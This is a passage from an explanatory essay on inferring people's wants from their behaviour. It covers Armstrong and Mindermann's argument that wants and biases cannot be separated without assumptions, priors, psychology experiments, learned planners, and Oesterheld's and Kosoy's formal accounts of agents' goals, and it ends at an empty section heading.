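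But physicists can set up many small systems with different starting conditions and check whether the same law holds in each. Nobody disputes that moving a ball to the top of a ramp changes the conditions and not the law of gravity. The woman's observer, who sees only one policy, presumably produced by one reward function, can't run a comparable test because the same planner never appears with a different reward function. A drug that suppresses appetite might stop her ordering dessert, but the observer would still have to decide whether it had changed what she wants or how she decides.

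Armstrong illustrates this with a machine that has a two-line program. It presses one button repeatedly, starting with the left, and each press of a switch changes which button it presses. If the machine wants to press the left button, the switch forces it to act against its wishes, like coercive brain surgery. If it wants to press the right button, the switch frees it from an obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing. An observer can read the whole program and predict the machine perfectly without learning which description is right, and there is probably nothing more to learn about so simple a machine.

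The comparison with physics therefore weakens the case against simplicity but doesn't overturn it. It shows that absurd rivals of nearly the same length don't discredit an explanation, so Armstrong and Mindermann need their conjecture as well as the theorems about the three diners. But the observer still has nothing like the physicist's experiments, and the comparison doesn't help with the minus signs.

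### Penalising slow programs

A pure simplicity prior ignores how long a program takes to run. The shortest program for the woman's policy might therefore simulate an entire universe with simple laws until a civilisation in it writes down her policy, then output what was written. This would take an enormous number of steps and have nothing to do with how she decides about dessert. A *speed prior* penalises running time as well as length, which seems more appropriate for human minds because they have to reach decisions in seconds.

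Armstrong and Mindermann consider two versions. The first adds the logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length, so doubling the running time adds one bit. The second adds the number of steps itself, which penalises long running times much more heavily. The second would all but eliminate the program with the flaming letters. The first might not, because even 10¹²⁰ steps would add only about 400 bits, and the program could be shorter than the alternatives by more than that.

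A speed prior puts the contented diner at a disadvantage, though perhaps only a small one, unless planners can read the code of reward functions. Her planner compares all the options, and her reward function runs the whole policy again for each one to check whether it matches. On a menu with 1,024 items, the policy runs 1,024 times for a single order, which adds about 10 bits under the milder penalty. The indifferent diner's planner runs the policy only once, so she avoids these extra bits. If the contented diner's planner can inspect the reward function's code, it can recognise the wrapper, skip the comparison and run the policy just once. The same change makes the contrary diner equally fast. Armstrong and Mindermann give only a sketch of this proof.

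They also consider other ways of changing the prior. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function doesn't help, because the indifferent diner has the simplest possible reward function. Limiting only the complexity of the planner doesn't exclude the contented diner, who has one of the simplest planners. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three. But someone could then describe the woman as indifferent on weekdays and contented at weekends, and adjust the split until the two parts had the required complexity. And no one seems to have a reason to expect wants and ways of deciding to be equally complex, apart from the wish to avoid these examples.

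In machine learning, the nearest equivalent of a simplicity prior is regularisation, which penalises complex models during training. Rohin Shah, who introduced a repost of Armstrong's argument, notes that the proof applies to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every form of regularisation, but takes it to suggest that regularisation would fail too. Working systems avoid the absurd pairs because their designers exclude them in advance. The Google Maps model, for instance, can't treat drivers as indifferent to where they go, because its planners all seek high rewards. *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* would add a different criterion, by first defining how intelligent an agent is and then looking for its goals in the remaining differences in behaviour.

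A speed prior makes it somewhat more likely that the best program for the woman's policy resembles what goes on in her head. It is much less clear that this program would consist of a planner and a reward function. It might instead have one part for habit, another that responds to blood sugar, and another that makes it awkward to refuse a waiter. An observer who found this program and knew it was the shortest and fastest would still have to decide whether the craving she feels when the dessert trolley arrives is one of her wants or something that keeps her from getting what she wants.

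## Assumptions that can separate wants from errors

When a woman orders dessert every evening and complains about it every morning, most people would say that she gives in to temptation. Her behaviour alone doesn't support this explanation over absurd alternatives, so people must also be making assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these, which nobody can derive from observation alone, *normative assumptions*. Their theorems apply to human observers as well as computers, so two people who agree about what a third person wants must already share some of these assumptions.

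### How much is missing

In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong restates the claim that a person's wants and biases together contain more information than the person's behaviour does, and concludes that normative assumptions must supply the rest. (The claim still depends on there being no short program that leads from the behaviour to the wants.)

A commenter objects that behaviour contains a lot of information that has nothing to do with wants. For example, a list of the woman's wants could leave out how she holds her fork. The reply is that "she is always fully rational" accounts for everything she does, including how she holds her fork, and is simpler than any account that mentions biases. Both points can be true. The list of her wants may be quite short, but the observer still has to know which of many short summaries of her behaviour is that list.

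Simple assumptions can supply some of the missing information. If we assume that the woman gets what she wants more often than she would by chance, we can rule out the account on which she wants the opposite of everything she pursues. We can't yet rule out the account on which she wants whatever she does, because on that account she always gets what she wants. Adding the assumption that people sometimes make mistakes rules out that account too, but leaves open whether dessert is one of the mistakes.

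Armstrong suggests that an AI system that already understood human concepts might need only one instruction, to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. In the discussion of the post, this is expected to come closer to the right assumptions than other approaches, but not to find them exactly. The instruction is short because it relies mostly on the system's understanding of human concepts, which the designers would first have to build in.

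### Looking inside

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who can see how a person reaches a decision as well as what she decides. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, a very strong hand. Given the seven cards she can see, Bob could hold any of 990 pairs, and only one of them would beat her. Based on the cards alone, his chance of winning is about 0.1 percent, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means the better hand takes the money.

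She may want the money. Or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large sum. Either of these programs would make her call:

| What Alice wants | How she estimates her chance of winning | When she calls |
|---|---|---|
| To win the money | From the cards | If the chance is above 50% |
| To let Bob win | From Bob's manner | If the chance is below 50% |

The two reward functions are exact opposites, and this one decision doesn't distinguish them, but anyone who could read the program would know which was right. Seeing how a decision is made narrows the set of planner-reward pairs, because a pair must then match the steps of the decision as well as its result. This would count against the explanation that the diner wants whatever she does, unless something in her head compared each action with her own policy.

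This is difficult because the reader has to know what the steps mean. Suppose the second program, with its labels removed, computes a number from Bob's manner and calls if the number is below one half. Alice wants to lose if the number is her own chance of winning, but she wants to win if it is Bob's. Neurons don't come with labels, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their method needs a solution to *symbol grounding*, the old problem of saying what the symbols inside a system stand for. In the discussion of *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020), Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of someone's brain would help. Armstrong guessed that it would not, without a further function that turned a snapshot of the brain into beliefs, preferences and biases.

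A modest assumption helps us construct such a function. If the number in Alice's head is high on nights when Bob has good cards and low when he is bluffing, it is reasonable to treat it as an estimate of Bob's chances. This works for beliefs because we can compare them with facts outside the head. It works less well for wants, because no fact outside the woman's head would show whether her craving for dessert is one of her wants.

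Alice's friends would probably watch her play on other nights, for example when she knew Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would usually answer the question for a human Alice, but they say it works only because anyone who watches her already assumes a lot about people.

### The way people read one another

Experiments can help to identify any assumptions people share about wants. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) gave students 47 cards, each showing a person's choice from up to five bags of candy. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked candy X. The researchers compared the rankings with a model in which the values of the candies in a bag add up, people choose by the softmax formula, and the observer uses Bayes' rule to infer preferences from choices.

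In a simple version of the model, each candy is worth 1 or 2 points, and the observer starts with a probability of 40 percent that X is worth 2. If someone chooses X over one other candy, the probability rises to 51 percent. If they choose it over two other candies, it rises to 56 percent. If they choose a bag with X and a second candy over a bag with only one candy, it rises to just 45 percent, because they may have wanted the second candy or more candy.

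The full model's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking, although the researchers had not fitted it to their answers. A rival model, which scored each choice on ten features such as the number of candies passed up, did no better even after fitting. In a second experiment, participants compared someone who chose X over two single candies with someone who chose X and another candy over two bags of two candies. Older rules of thumb give conflicting answers here because the second person passed up more candies but also received more. Participants thought the first person liked X more, as the model predicts.

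About half of the students in the first experiment saw the same choices with electric shocks in place of candies, and ranked them by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X. Their rankings were substantially different. Someone who takes two candies rather than one has revealed very little, but someone who takes two shocks rather than one must not mind them much. The students could draw opposite conclusions from the same pattern of choices because they already knew that people like candy and dislike shocks. An observer without that knowledge would have had no reason to treat the two sets of cards differently. (The model fitted the shock rankings less well, and for 21 of 39 students a single feature predicted them better.)

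A third experiment tested whether people expect others to choose perfectly. Participants thought that someone who had made the same choice several times liked X more than someone who had made it once. If people always took what they wanted most, repeating the choice would add no evidence. The participants therefore assumed some noise, which Jern and colleagues attribute to hidden considerations, such as calories or a taste for variety, rather than to error. Their experiments therefore show what assumptions people share about ordinary choices, but not how people decide that somebody has chosen wrongly. The choosers were also hypothetical, so nobody could check whether the participants' inferences were true. The same paper cites evidence that people partly project their own tastes onto others. In a study by Yesim Orhun and Oleg Urminsky, people's attitudes to political candidates influenced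 how they thought others felt about those candidates, even others who had voted differently.

Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, arguing that a person's preferences are an interpretation, not a fact about the world. The interpretation feels like a fact because human brains produce it easily and people arrive at much the same one. Similarly, "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple explanation of thunder because human brains have built-in machinery for understanding anger, even though the explanation is far more complicated than electromagnetism. Without such machinery, an AI system could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational.

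A commenter called Veedrac replies that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this is factually wrong. He compares preferences to temperature. We could devise a scale that gives colder things higher numbers, but which of two cups is hotter would still be a matter of fact. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorems prove that wants aren't real. It is less helpful to an observer, who can test which cup is hotter by putting them in contact but has no agreed test for which of a person's states are wants. Armstrong answers that preferences in a subjective sense are enough, provided designers can get the human way of interpreting people into the machine. Designers would need to do this even if Veedrac is right, unless they found another way to detect liking.

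Using the way people interpret each other would rule out all the absurd diners at once, since hardly anyone would believe in them. It would be least reliable where people disagree about each other or have no experience, such as with someone whose brain implant changes what she enjoys.

### A few labelled examples

Byrnes suggests that a system could learn what "wanting" means from examples, without a definition. People learn what "stuffy" means this way, from a few stuffy rooms, and they stay unsure about borderline cases. The system would first learn to predict people without using the concept of wanting. It would then see examples labelled as wanting to take a walk or wanting to be accepted, and form a rough category around them.

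Armstrong describes an optimistic case in which a few labels would be enough, such as one marking the anchoring effect in a particular experiment as a bias. A system could then use the vast amount of information in psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels as evidence about people's wants and errors. Without such labels, a psychology paper is just another piece of human behaviour, and a system could predict every word of it while still modelling people as fully rational.

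On the pessimistic view, the labels don't define a clear category. Hindsight bias and racial prejudice have little in common, while anchoring is formally very similar to a taste. Suppose a shopper pays more for wine after writing down a high number, and also pays more when the shop plays French music. Most people would call the first effect an error. The second could be an error too, or she might enjoy French wine more when she is in the mood for France. A system given a label for only the first effect could reasonably classify the second either way, and more intelligence wouldn't help because the label is consistent with both answers. If the system chose wrongly, the designers could correct it and add an example, but it might go wrong again in the next area without labels.

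Labels are also stated judgements, which inference from behaviour was supposed to replace. But a system may need much less feedback in the form of labels than ratings, because a rating covers one person and one item, whereas a label such as "anchoring is a bias" could apply to everyone. The drawback is that whoever writes the labels decides what counts as an error in other people. If the labellers regard nightly desserts as a weakness, the system will tend to treat them that way too, even for a woman who disagrees.

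In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested a way to use a person's own judgement. People often approve of something other than what they do. For example, they give more weight to the future in their stated preferences than in their choices. If a person's wants stay the same whether she is acting or judging, any difference between what she does and what she approves of must come from a bias in her actions or her judgements. A system could use such differences to look for biases, and might then need fewer labels.

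But a difference between what someone does and what they approve of doesn't show which is biased. If the woman orders dessert on most evenings and disapproves on most mornings, she may be weak-willed in the evening or too strict in the morning. Martin expects approval to be less biased than action, or at least differently biased, but agrees that the system would still need some labels. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases, and that the order of questions can change what people say they value.

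Researchers can also try to change people's answers to fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people can be influenced to express preferences that better match the model a training method assumes. This could make labelled comparisons easier to interpret, but it can't be applied to records of what people did before anyone instructed them.

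### Errors as economies of thought

Many apparent errors may come from a sensible use of limited time, attention and memory. On this *resource-rational* view, a person's planner is the best one available given those limits. This rules out many possible planners, including the diner who always takes the worst option and probably also the one who wants nothing, since she would have no reason to put effort into deciding. It doesn't rule out the diner who wants whatever she does, because her choices are already perfect. The view therefore has to be combined with some limit on what people can want.

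In the model from the driving study by Banerjee and colleagues, a simulated driver selects which objects to pay attention to before setting off. The model scores each selection by how well the driver would do by planning as if only those objects existed, minus one point for each object selected. When overtaking, for example, it is worth attending to the car ahead and the car in the passing lane, but not to one parked at the roadside. Another term represents habits of attention, such as a southern California driver's habit of rarely thinking about ice.

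The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits on small maps containing ice, traffic cones and parked cars, then estimated the habits from 125 trips per driver. The estimates were good for ice and cones but worse for parked cars. Hitting a parked car lost a driver 100 points, so even drivers prone to ignoring parked cars usually paid attention to them, and the habit had little effect on their behaviour. People's most serious blind spots may therefore be hard to detect from ordinary records.

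They also simulated an analyst who mistakes inattention for a want. The simulated driver tended to overlook ice and crossed two icy patches about equally often. The analyst's model assumed full attention but allowed for a liking for ice, random errors and a different discount rate. In the best fit, the driver mostly crossed one of the patches and sometimes failed to reach the destination. So when the possible wants are limited in advance, a bias can produce behaviour that none of them explains.

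Banerjee and colleagues assumed that they knew everything else the drivers wanted, and left estimating wants and attention together to later work. When wants are unknown, the effort of thinking can hide how much someone cares. Suppose a shopper takes the first jar of jam on the shelf. The best jar might be worth 2 points more to her, while the effort of comparing labels would take away 3. Or the best jar might be worth half a point more, while the effort would take away 1. She takes the first jar in both cases, but an assistant who found her the best one would do her four times as much good in the first case.

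Armstrong and Mindermann object to a more ambitious version, which would explain biases as the best use of limited thought in the environment where humans evolved. They think it would be extremely difficult to carry out. They also point out that it assumes people roughly aim to pass on their genes, so it would count using contraception as a mistake. The objection doesn't apply to models that set the penalty for thinking in the present task, as in the driving study.

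### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid specifying any biases. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. To infer a person's wants, they held the trained network fixed and adjusted the reward function until the network's policy matched the person's.

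They first assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks, so one planner has to explain her behaviour on thousands of maps. This doesn't rule out a person who, on every map, pursues the opposite of what she wants, so they added one of two further assumptions. One is that the researchers know what the person wants on some of the maps, and the network learns her biases from those maps. The other is that the person is close to a perfect planner, so the network learns to imitate a perfect planner before it adapts to her.

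The tests used 12 kinds of simulated person, some with biases such as hyperbolic discounting or overconfidence, and half of them with softmax noise. Each moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. The score is the percentage of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred wants:

| Simulated person | Network assumes perfect planning | Network learns from known wants | Network adapts from a near-perfect start | Exact planner, no learning |
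|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87.3 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive hyperbolic discounter | 86.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Perfect planner with noise | 8.5 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive discounter with noise | 52.8 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Among the networks, learning the planner worked better on average than assuming a wrong one. But a network only approximates planning, and the exact planner in the last column did better with every noiseless person, even though it ignored their biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximating planning was much larger than the benefit of learning the planner. Their averages look more favourable to learning, because the exact planner did very badly with some of the noisy people, and real people are noisy.

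Removing the near-perfect start cut the average score from 86.4 to 2.6 percent, so the inferred wants were almost worthless. Yet the network's predictions improved. On new maps with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72 percent of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64 percent for the version with the near-perfect start. An engineer who judged the two versions by their predictions would therefore have chosen the one that was worse at inferring wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems would lead one to expect that a system can get better at predicting someone while getting what she wants completely wrong.

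These results all came from simulated people with one bias each. Shah and colleagues think real people probably have different biases on different tasks, which would undermine their first assumption. They also hoped that better planning networks would reduce the loss.

Some later work has looked at when biases can be identified. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example where a bias helps the observer. Two rewards of different size lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away regardless of which reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. This only helps an observer who knows the person is an optimist.

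Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that an observer may be unable to tell from a person's choices whether his memory is biased. Suppose one café makes good coffee 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, and a man remembers half of all bad cups as good. The cafés will seem to him to be good 80 and 70 percent of the time, so he will choose between them exactly as an unbiased man would if those were the true rates. An observer who sees only which café he visits, and doesn't know how good the coffee is, can only guess whether he is biased, however many visits the observer sees.

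The observer can do better by intervening if the man has a confirmation bias, meaning that he dismisses more bad cups the surer he is that a café is good. The researchers imagine giving him a run of bad cups at his favourite café. An unbiased man would learn to go elsewhere, while a biased man who believed strongly enough in the café would keep coming back. They prove that the observer can tell the two apart with as little error as he likes, provided the run is long enough and the man is confident enough at the start. This test may not work for biases that don't depend on belief. For example, a man who mistakes some good cups for bad, but never the reverse, would judge a run of bad cups just as an unbiased man would.

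The proof also assumes that both men want only good coffee. A man who came back after ten bad cups might like the barista. The intervention can show that his behaviour doesn't respond to bad coffee, but calling this a bias requires an assumption about what he wants.

### What language models may already assume

Large language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people describe, excuse and criticise one another, so they may have picked up how people tell wants from errors without anyone writing the method down. In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, a system can predict psychology papers without using them as evidence about wants. Even so, if a language model can predict what a sensible friend would say about the woman and her desserts, designers can ask for that judgement and act on it. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the text contains human judgements about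 wants and errors as well as behaviour. But the model would also learn people's mistakes about each other, and where people disagree, its answer might depend on how someone phrased the question.

Researchers have begun to use language models for parts of a larger inference. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a model to generate hypotheses about which restaurants a person prefers and to estimate how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. The method then updates the probabilities of the hypotheses as the person moves. The paper compares several versions of the method with an exact Bayesian calculation while varying which restaurants are open. One prompt includes the probability of every action under every hypothesis. Those probabilities already specify how the person chooses actions given their preferences, so using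 them correctly shows that the model can do the calculation, but not that it can model how people err.

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses a language model for a different part of the problem, suggesting what else the person might have done, given the situation and the question the observer is trying to answer. The candy experiments showed that what a choice reveals depends on what the person passed up, but in everyday life the observer has no list of these options. A separate model of planning draws the inference, so the method uses the language model's common sense without relying on its output for what the person wants.

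There is also some evidence that language models don't share people's goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people and five models chose which goals to pursue. The models included GPT-5 and Centaur, which was trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept exploiting a single solution or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. This is a reason not to use these models as substitutes for people, but it is only weak evidence about whether the models understand people, because a model could describe someone's wants and mistakes accurately without choosing as that person would.

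None of these three studies tests whether a language model can separate wants from errors. Researchers could test this fairly by paying people to reach particular goals, giving some of them false information or too little time, and asking a model to infer from their actions what each person was paid to do and what went wrong. The researchers could check the model's answers because they had set the goals. This method would not work for the woman in the restaurant, because nobody assigned her wants.

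## Finding agents and their goals in a physical world

Every method so far relies on someone having already identified the person to study. The analyst knows that the diner is the woman at the table and not the waiter, that ordering and declining are her actions, and that she sees the menu. A physicist's description of the restaurant would list only particles and their movements, without marking which particles make up the woman, the waiter or the dessert trolley. An AI system that learned about the world at that level would have to find the people in it before it could infer what they want. It would also have to decide whether objects such as thermostats have goals.

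Preference utilitarians hold that the best world is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives one formal account of what that would mean in a world made only of physics. Its model world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that are each in one of a few states, with a fixed rule that computes the next state of the whole set from the present one. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, each cell in a grid is on or off, and patterns of cells move across the grid and collide. Oesterheld calls any finite set of cells, together with their states at one moment, a *structure*. A thermostat, a brain, half a brain and a patch of empty space would all be structures.

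To find out what a very odd organism wants, people might put it in different surroundings and see what it brings about. But entropy, or disorder, rises almost everywhere with or without the organism, so a rise in entropy is no sign that the organism wants one. Some goals are also implausible from the start because they are so complicated. Oesterheld uses Bayes' rule to allow for both points:

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

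Here u is a utility function over whole histories of the world, and P(u) is a simplicity prior. The likelihood, P(structure | u), is the chance that an imaginary person who wants to maximise u, and can fill that region of the world with any structure at all, would pick the structure that is there. For example, if almost any structure would raise entropy equally well, someone who wanted to maximise entropy would have little reason to pick this one, so the likelihood would be low.

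Oesterheld treats "u is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "u was the goal of whoever chose it", although nobody chose it. He adapted the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described how people predict what things will do by assuming they rationally pursue goals. Oesterheld instead starts with the structure and infers its goals. He does not think the calculation uncovers a hidden true intention, since there is nothing beyond the structure to uncover.

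### What a thermostat wants

Suppose that 1,000 different devices would fit in a certain space on the restaurant wall. The one that is there turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above. Three hypotheses about its goal are:

| Goal | Length | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the room at 20 degrees | 10 bits | 0.5 | 0.00049 | 80% |
| Indifferent | 3 bits | 0.001 | 0.00012 | 20% |
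| Be exactly this device | 40 bits | 1 | about 10⁻¹² | almost 0 |

An indifferent chooser would pick each device equally often. Someone who wanted the room at 20 degrees would pick this one half the time if one other device worked equally well. Indifference starts with 128 times the weight of the 20-degree goal because it is 7 bits shorter, but it makes this choice 500 times less likely, so the 20-degree goal ends up about four times as probable. Wanting exactly this device would make the choice certain, but that goal is so much longer that its probability is only about one in 670 million. The opposite goal, keeping the room away from 20 degrees, would be nearly as short as the 20-degree goal, but hardly anyone who wanted that would install this thermostat. The method can tell a goal from its opposite only because it assumes that agents are good at achieving their goals.

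Assuming 40 bits favours the sensible answer, the 20-degree goal, because anyone with a numbered list of the 1,000 devices can name one of them in 10 bits. If "be device 613" takes 13 bits in total, its probability rises to 17 percent and the probability of the 20-degree goal falls to 66 percent.

Oesterheld defines a structure's welfare by multiplying the value each utility function assigns to the actual history by that function's probability, then adding up the results. Suppose the 20-degree goal has probability 0.8 and values a history by the share of time the room spends at 20 degrees, while indifference assigns every history 0. If the room is at 20 degrees 90 percent of the time, the thermostat's welfare is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If an open window lowers that share to 30 percent, its welfare falls to 0.24. Welfare here measures only how well the world matches the goals and doesn't require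 the thermostat to feel anything.

The value of a whole history is the sum of the welfare of every structure at every moment. Oesterheld hopes that rocks and empty space won't affect the comparison between histories, because only indifference explains them well. But the sum also counts the thermostat many times. If 20 neighbouring cells make no difference to how it works, about a million structures consist of the thermostat plus some of those cells. The extra cells lower all three likelihoods or priors by the same factor, so each of these structures also has an 80 percent chance of wanting the room at 20 degrees. The duplicates would do no harm if everything with goals were counted the same number of times, but nobody has shown that it is.

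Oesterheld sets aside the problem of scale, which is that u and 2u describe the same preferences, but 2u counts twice as much in the sum. In an infinite history, the sum may also diverge or depend on the order of addition, so he suggests adding up the differences between two histories instead. He worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the result. This concern is hard to check because the simplicity prior makes the calculation incomputable.

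### A brain in place of the thermostat

A likelihood of one half has the same effect as one extra bit of length. The 20-degree goal therefore uses 11 bits in all, against 40 for being exactly this device. In general, a goal beats the goal of being an exact copy if

length of the goal + log₂(1/likelihood) < length of the copy goal.

Suppose it takes a million bits to write down what the woman in the restaurant wants, and 10 billion to describe her exact brain. Describing her brain through her wants is then shorter if someone who shared them would have built exactly this brain with a probability above 2 to the power of minus 9.999 billion. The true probability could easily be smaller than even this tiny number. Nearly every cell in her brain contains the same DNA, so an exact description can give the DNA once and add an instruction to repeat it. But someone who cared only about achieving her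 goals could have filled each cell in many other ways, so the probability shrinks with every cell. That person would also have left out her migraines, which lowers the probability further. Evolution and a particular childhood built her brain, and the shortest description of it probably refers to them rather than to her goals.

If the theory selects the copy goal, which is to be exactly the brain she has at a given moment, it is no use for understanding how well she is doing. That goal is achieved as soon as her brain exists at that moment, and nothing that happens to her later can affect it. The formalism would then give weight to what happens to thermostats but not to what happens to people.

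One could instead suppose that the fictional chooser accepts any structure that serves the goal at least as well as the actual one, and favours those with short descriptions. Repeated DNA would then lower the likelihood no more than it lengthens the exact description, and the migraines would matter less. Oesterheld leaves room for such changes, saying that specifying the likelihood seems to require settling what makes a choice rational, on which decision theorists disagree.

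### From running programs to the user

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, arrived at a similar rule in a different way. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes her plan for an AI system that would infer its user's goals without asking. She first called the plan PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", then physicalist superimitation, and more recently computational superimitation.

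The system would first work out which programs the universe is running. It would use the framework from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, in which a hypothesis covers both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. ("Infra-Bayesian" methods use sets of probability distributions where ordinary Bayesian methods use one.) The system tests for a program by checking whether the world would look different if the program had a different output. If a robot would turn left when the program's output is 0 and right when it is 1, the world is running that program. The explanatory post *PreDCA* uses the example of a program that checks whether a huge number is prime.

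That example also shows that the test can count a program as running when nobody runs it. Suppose a computer checks whether the number is prime, and nobody runs a second program that checks whether it is composite. The two programs' outputs are always opposite, so if the second program's output changed, the world would have to look different. The test therefore counts both as running. Kosoy replies to this sort of objection that a person involves far more than one output. A world that contains a woman also contains everything she says and thinks along the way, and a program that shares only a single answer with her lacks the rest.

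The next step is to measure how far each program is an agent. For a program with a given policy and a candidate utility function U, the score is

g − K(U), where g = −log₂(the chance that a random policy does at least as well by U).

K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U. The score is high if the policy is unusually good at something that is easy to describe. Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, gives the example of Alice, who takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a big basket. Suppose the basket holds 40 different items, of which 8 are red, and give each goal a plausible length:

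| Alice's goal | Chance that random picks do as well | g | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red things | 1 in 1,306 | 10.4 | 5 bits | 5.4 |
| Red things in alphabetical order | 1 in 31,334 | 14.9 | 10 bits | 4.9 |
| Exactly these four, in this order | 1 in 2,193,360 | 21.1 | 25 bits | −3.9 |

The goal of picking exactly those four items scores below zero, because naming them takes more bits than the coincidence it explains. Soto doesn't mention that Alice's picks are in alphabetical order. The order would become part of her inferred goal in any language that could express it in fewer than 4.6 bits. A few more picks would probably show whether it belongs there.

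The system also has to decide whom to serve. A *precursor* is an agent that could have prevented the system from existing. Soto points out that this definition includes the user's cat, which could have gnawed through the power cable, and distant aliens, who could have invaded long ago. Early versions of the plan narrowed the list to agents with a close causal link to the system and intelligence within the human range. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy imagines that the system starts running in a room with one person, who sees everything it prints while it watches her through a camera. She affects the system, and is affected by it, more quickly than any other agent. The system discards any hypothesis about the universe that contains no such user or more than one.

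Finally, the system infers the user's utility function from the program she was running before the system began to influence her. That program would give the system her whole policy, not just a record of what she did. The system then chooses its own policy to maximize expected utility across the remaining hypotheses. Every part of this requires a far more detailed model of the world than anyone now has.

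### Wanting to act exactly like this brain

A commenter on *PreDCA* asks what "a random policy" means. If it means that every action is equally likely at every point, the score can favour an absurd goal. Suppose the woman's brain takes a billion bits to describe and her policy determines three billion choices between two actions. The goal of acting exactly as her brain would has a g of three billion and a length of about one billion bits, so it scores about two billion. A sensible goal that takes a million bits to describe but leaves half of the choices open would score at most about 1.5 billion. The system would infer that she wants to do whatever she does, as with the absurd planner-reward pairs described earlier.

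*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* avoids this by replacing g with the length of the shortest program that does at least as well by U. Only her own policy does as well by the copy goal as she does, and the shortest program for that policy is a billion bits long. The copy goal has to contain the policy, so it is about as long, and its score is roughly zero. Suppose her ordinary goals take a million bits to describe, and the shortest program that pursues them as well as she does is 500 bits longer than that. Her ordinary goals then score 500, which is higher than the copy goal's score. Kosoy explains the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency, and argues on this basis that, contrary to Armstrong and Mindermann, behaviour can reveal an agent's utility function.

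This is a good answer to the copy goal. It also excludes the opposite of her goals, because a very short program can do as badly at those as she does. But it helps much less with an ordinary weakness. Suppose she pursues sleep with great skill in the rest of her life but orders dessert whenever she sees it. Adding "and dessert" to her goals takes a few bits. It also adds a few bits to the shortest program that does as well as she does, because the program now has to order dessert. The two changes roughly cancel, so the score hardly distinguishes something she wants from a lapse. If anything, it favours counting dessert as a want, since a program that skipped dessert could be worse than she is at everything else and still match her total sleep. Soto expects the preference for simple functions to pick out people's values rather than their biases because biases are more complex, but a weakness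 for sugar isn't complex.

The 500 bits in the example are roughly the length of a planner. In a world small enough to search completely, though, one short program can find the best policy for any goal. The shortest program for pursuing a goal is then never much longer than the goal's description, so nothing can score highly. Kosoy plans to replace the measure with one that accounts for limits on computing, which would make planning well harder.

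It is also unclear how precisely even a perfect agent's policy would determine its goals. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two utility functions, the two must agree closely, in a sense she defined, about the value of what happens. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she accepted that the conjecture as stated is false. Suppose there is some action the agent never performs. Changing the utility of everything after that action to zero gives the agent no reason to act differently. She suggested possible repairs, but the underlying difficulty, which earlier methods also met, is that behaviour provides little evidence about the value of what people avoid.

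A harder problem arises because the system should ideally pursue the person's goals more effectively than she does. Kosoy acknowledges that it could presumably infer those goals perfectly only if she were already a perfect agent, in which case it could not improve on her. If she is less than perfect, mistakes about her goals might cancel out the benefits of better planning. Kosoy suggests modelling the system as having more computing power than the person, giving it an advantage that might offset those mistakes. Nobody has yet shown that this advantage would be large enough.

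Many people object that humans have no utility function. Kosoy replies that asking whether an AI system is good for us already assumes that we have values, at least approximately. The sun has no exact centre of mass either, because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to it, but astronomers use the concept without trouble. This is a fair answer to someone who denies that people have values at all. But astronomers who draw the edge of the sun differently get nearly the same centre, whereas the dessert example suggests that small differences in how one scores a person could move desserts across the line.

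### Erased evidence and simulated universes

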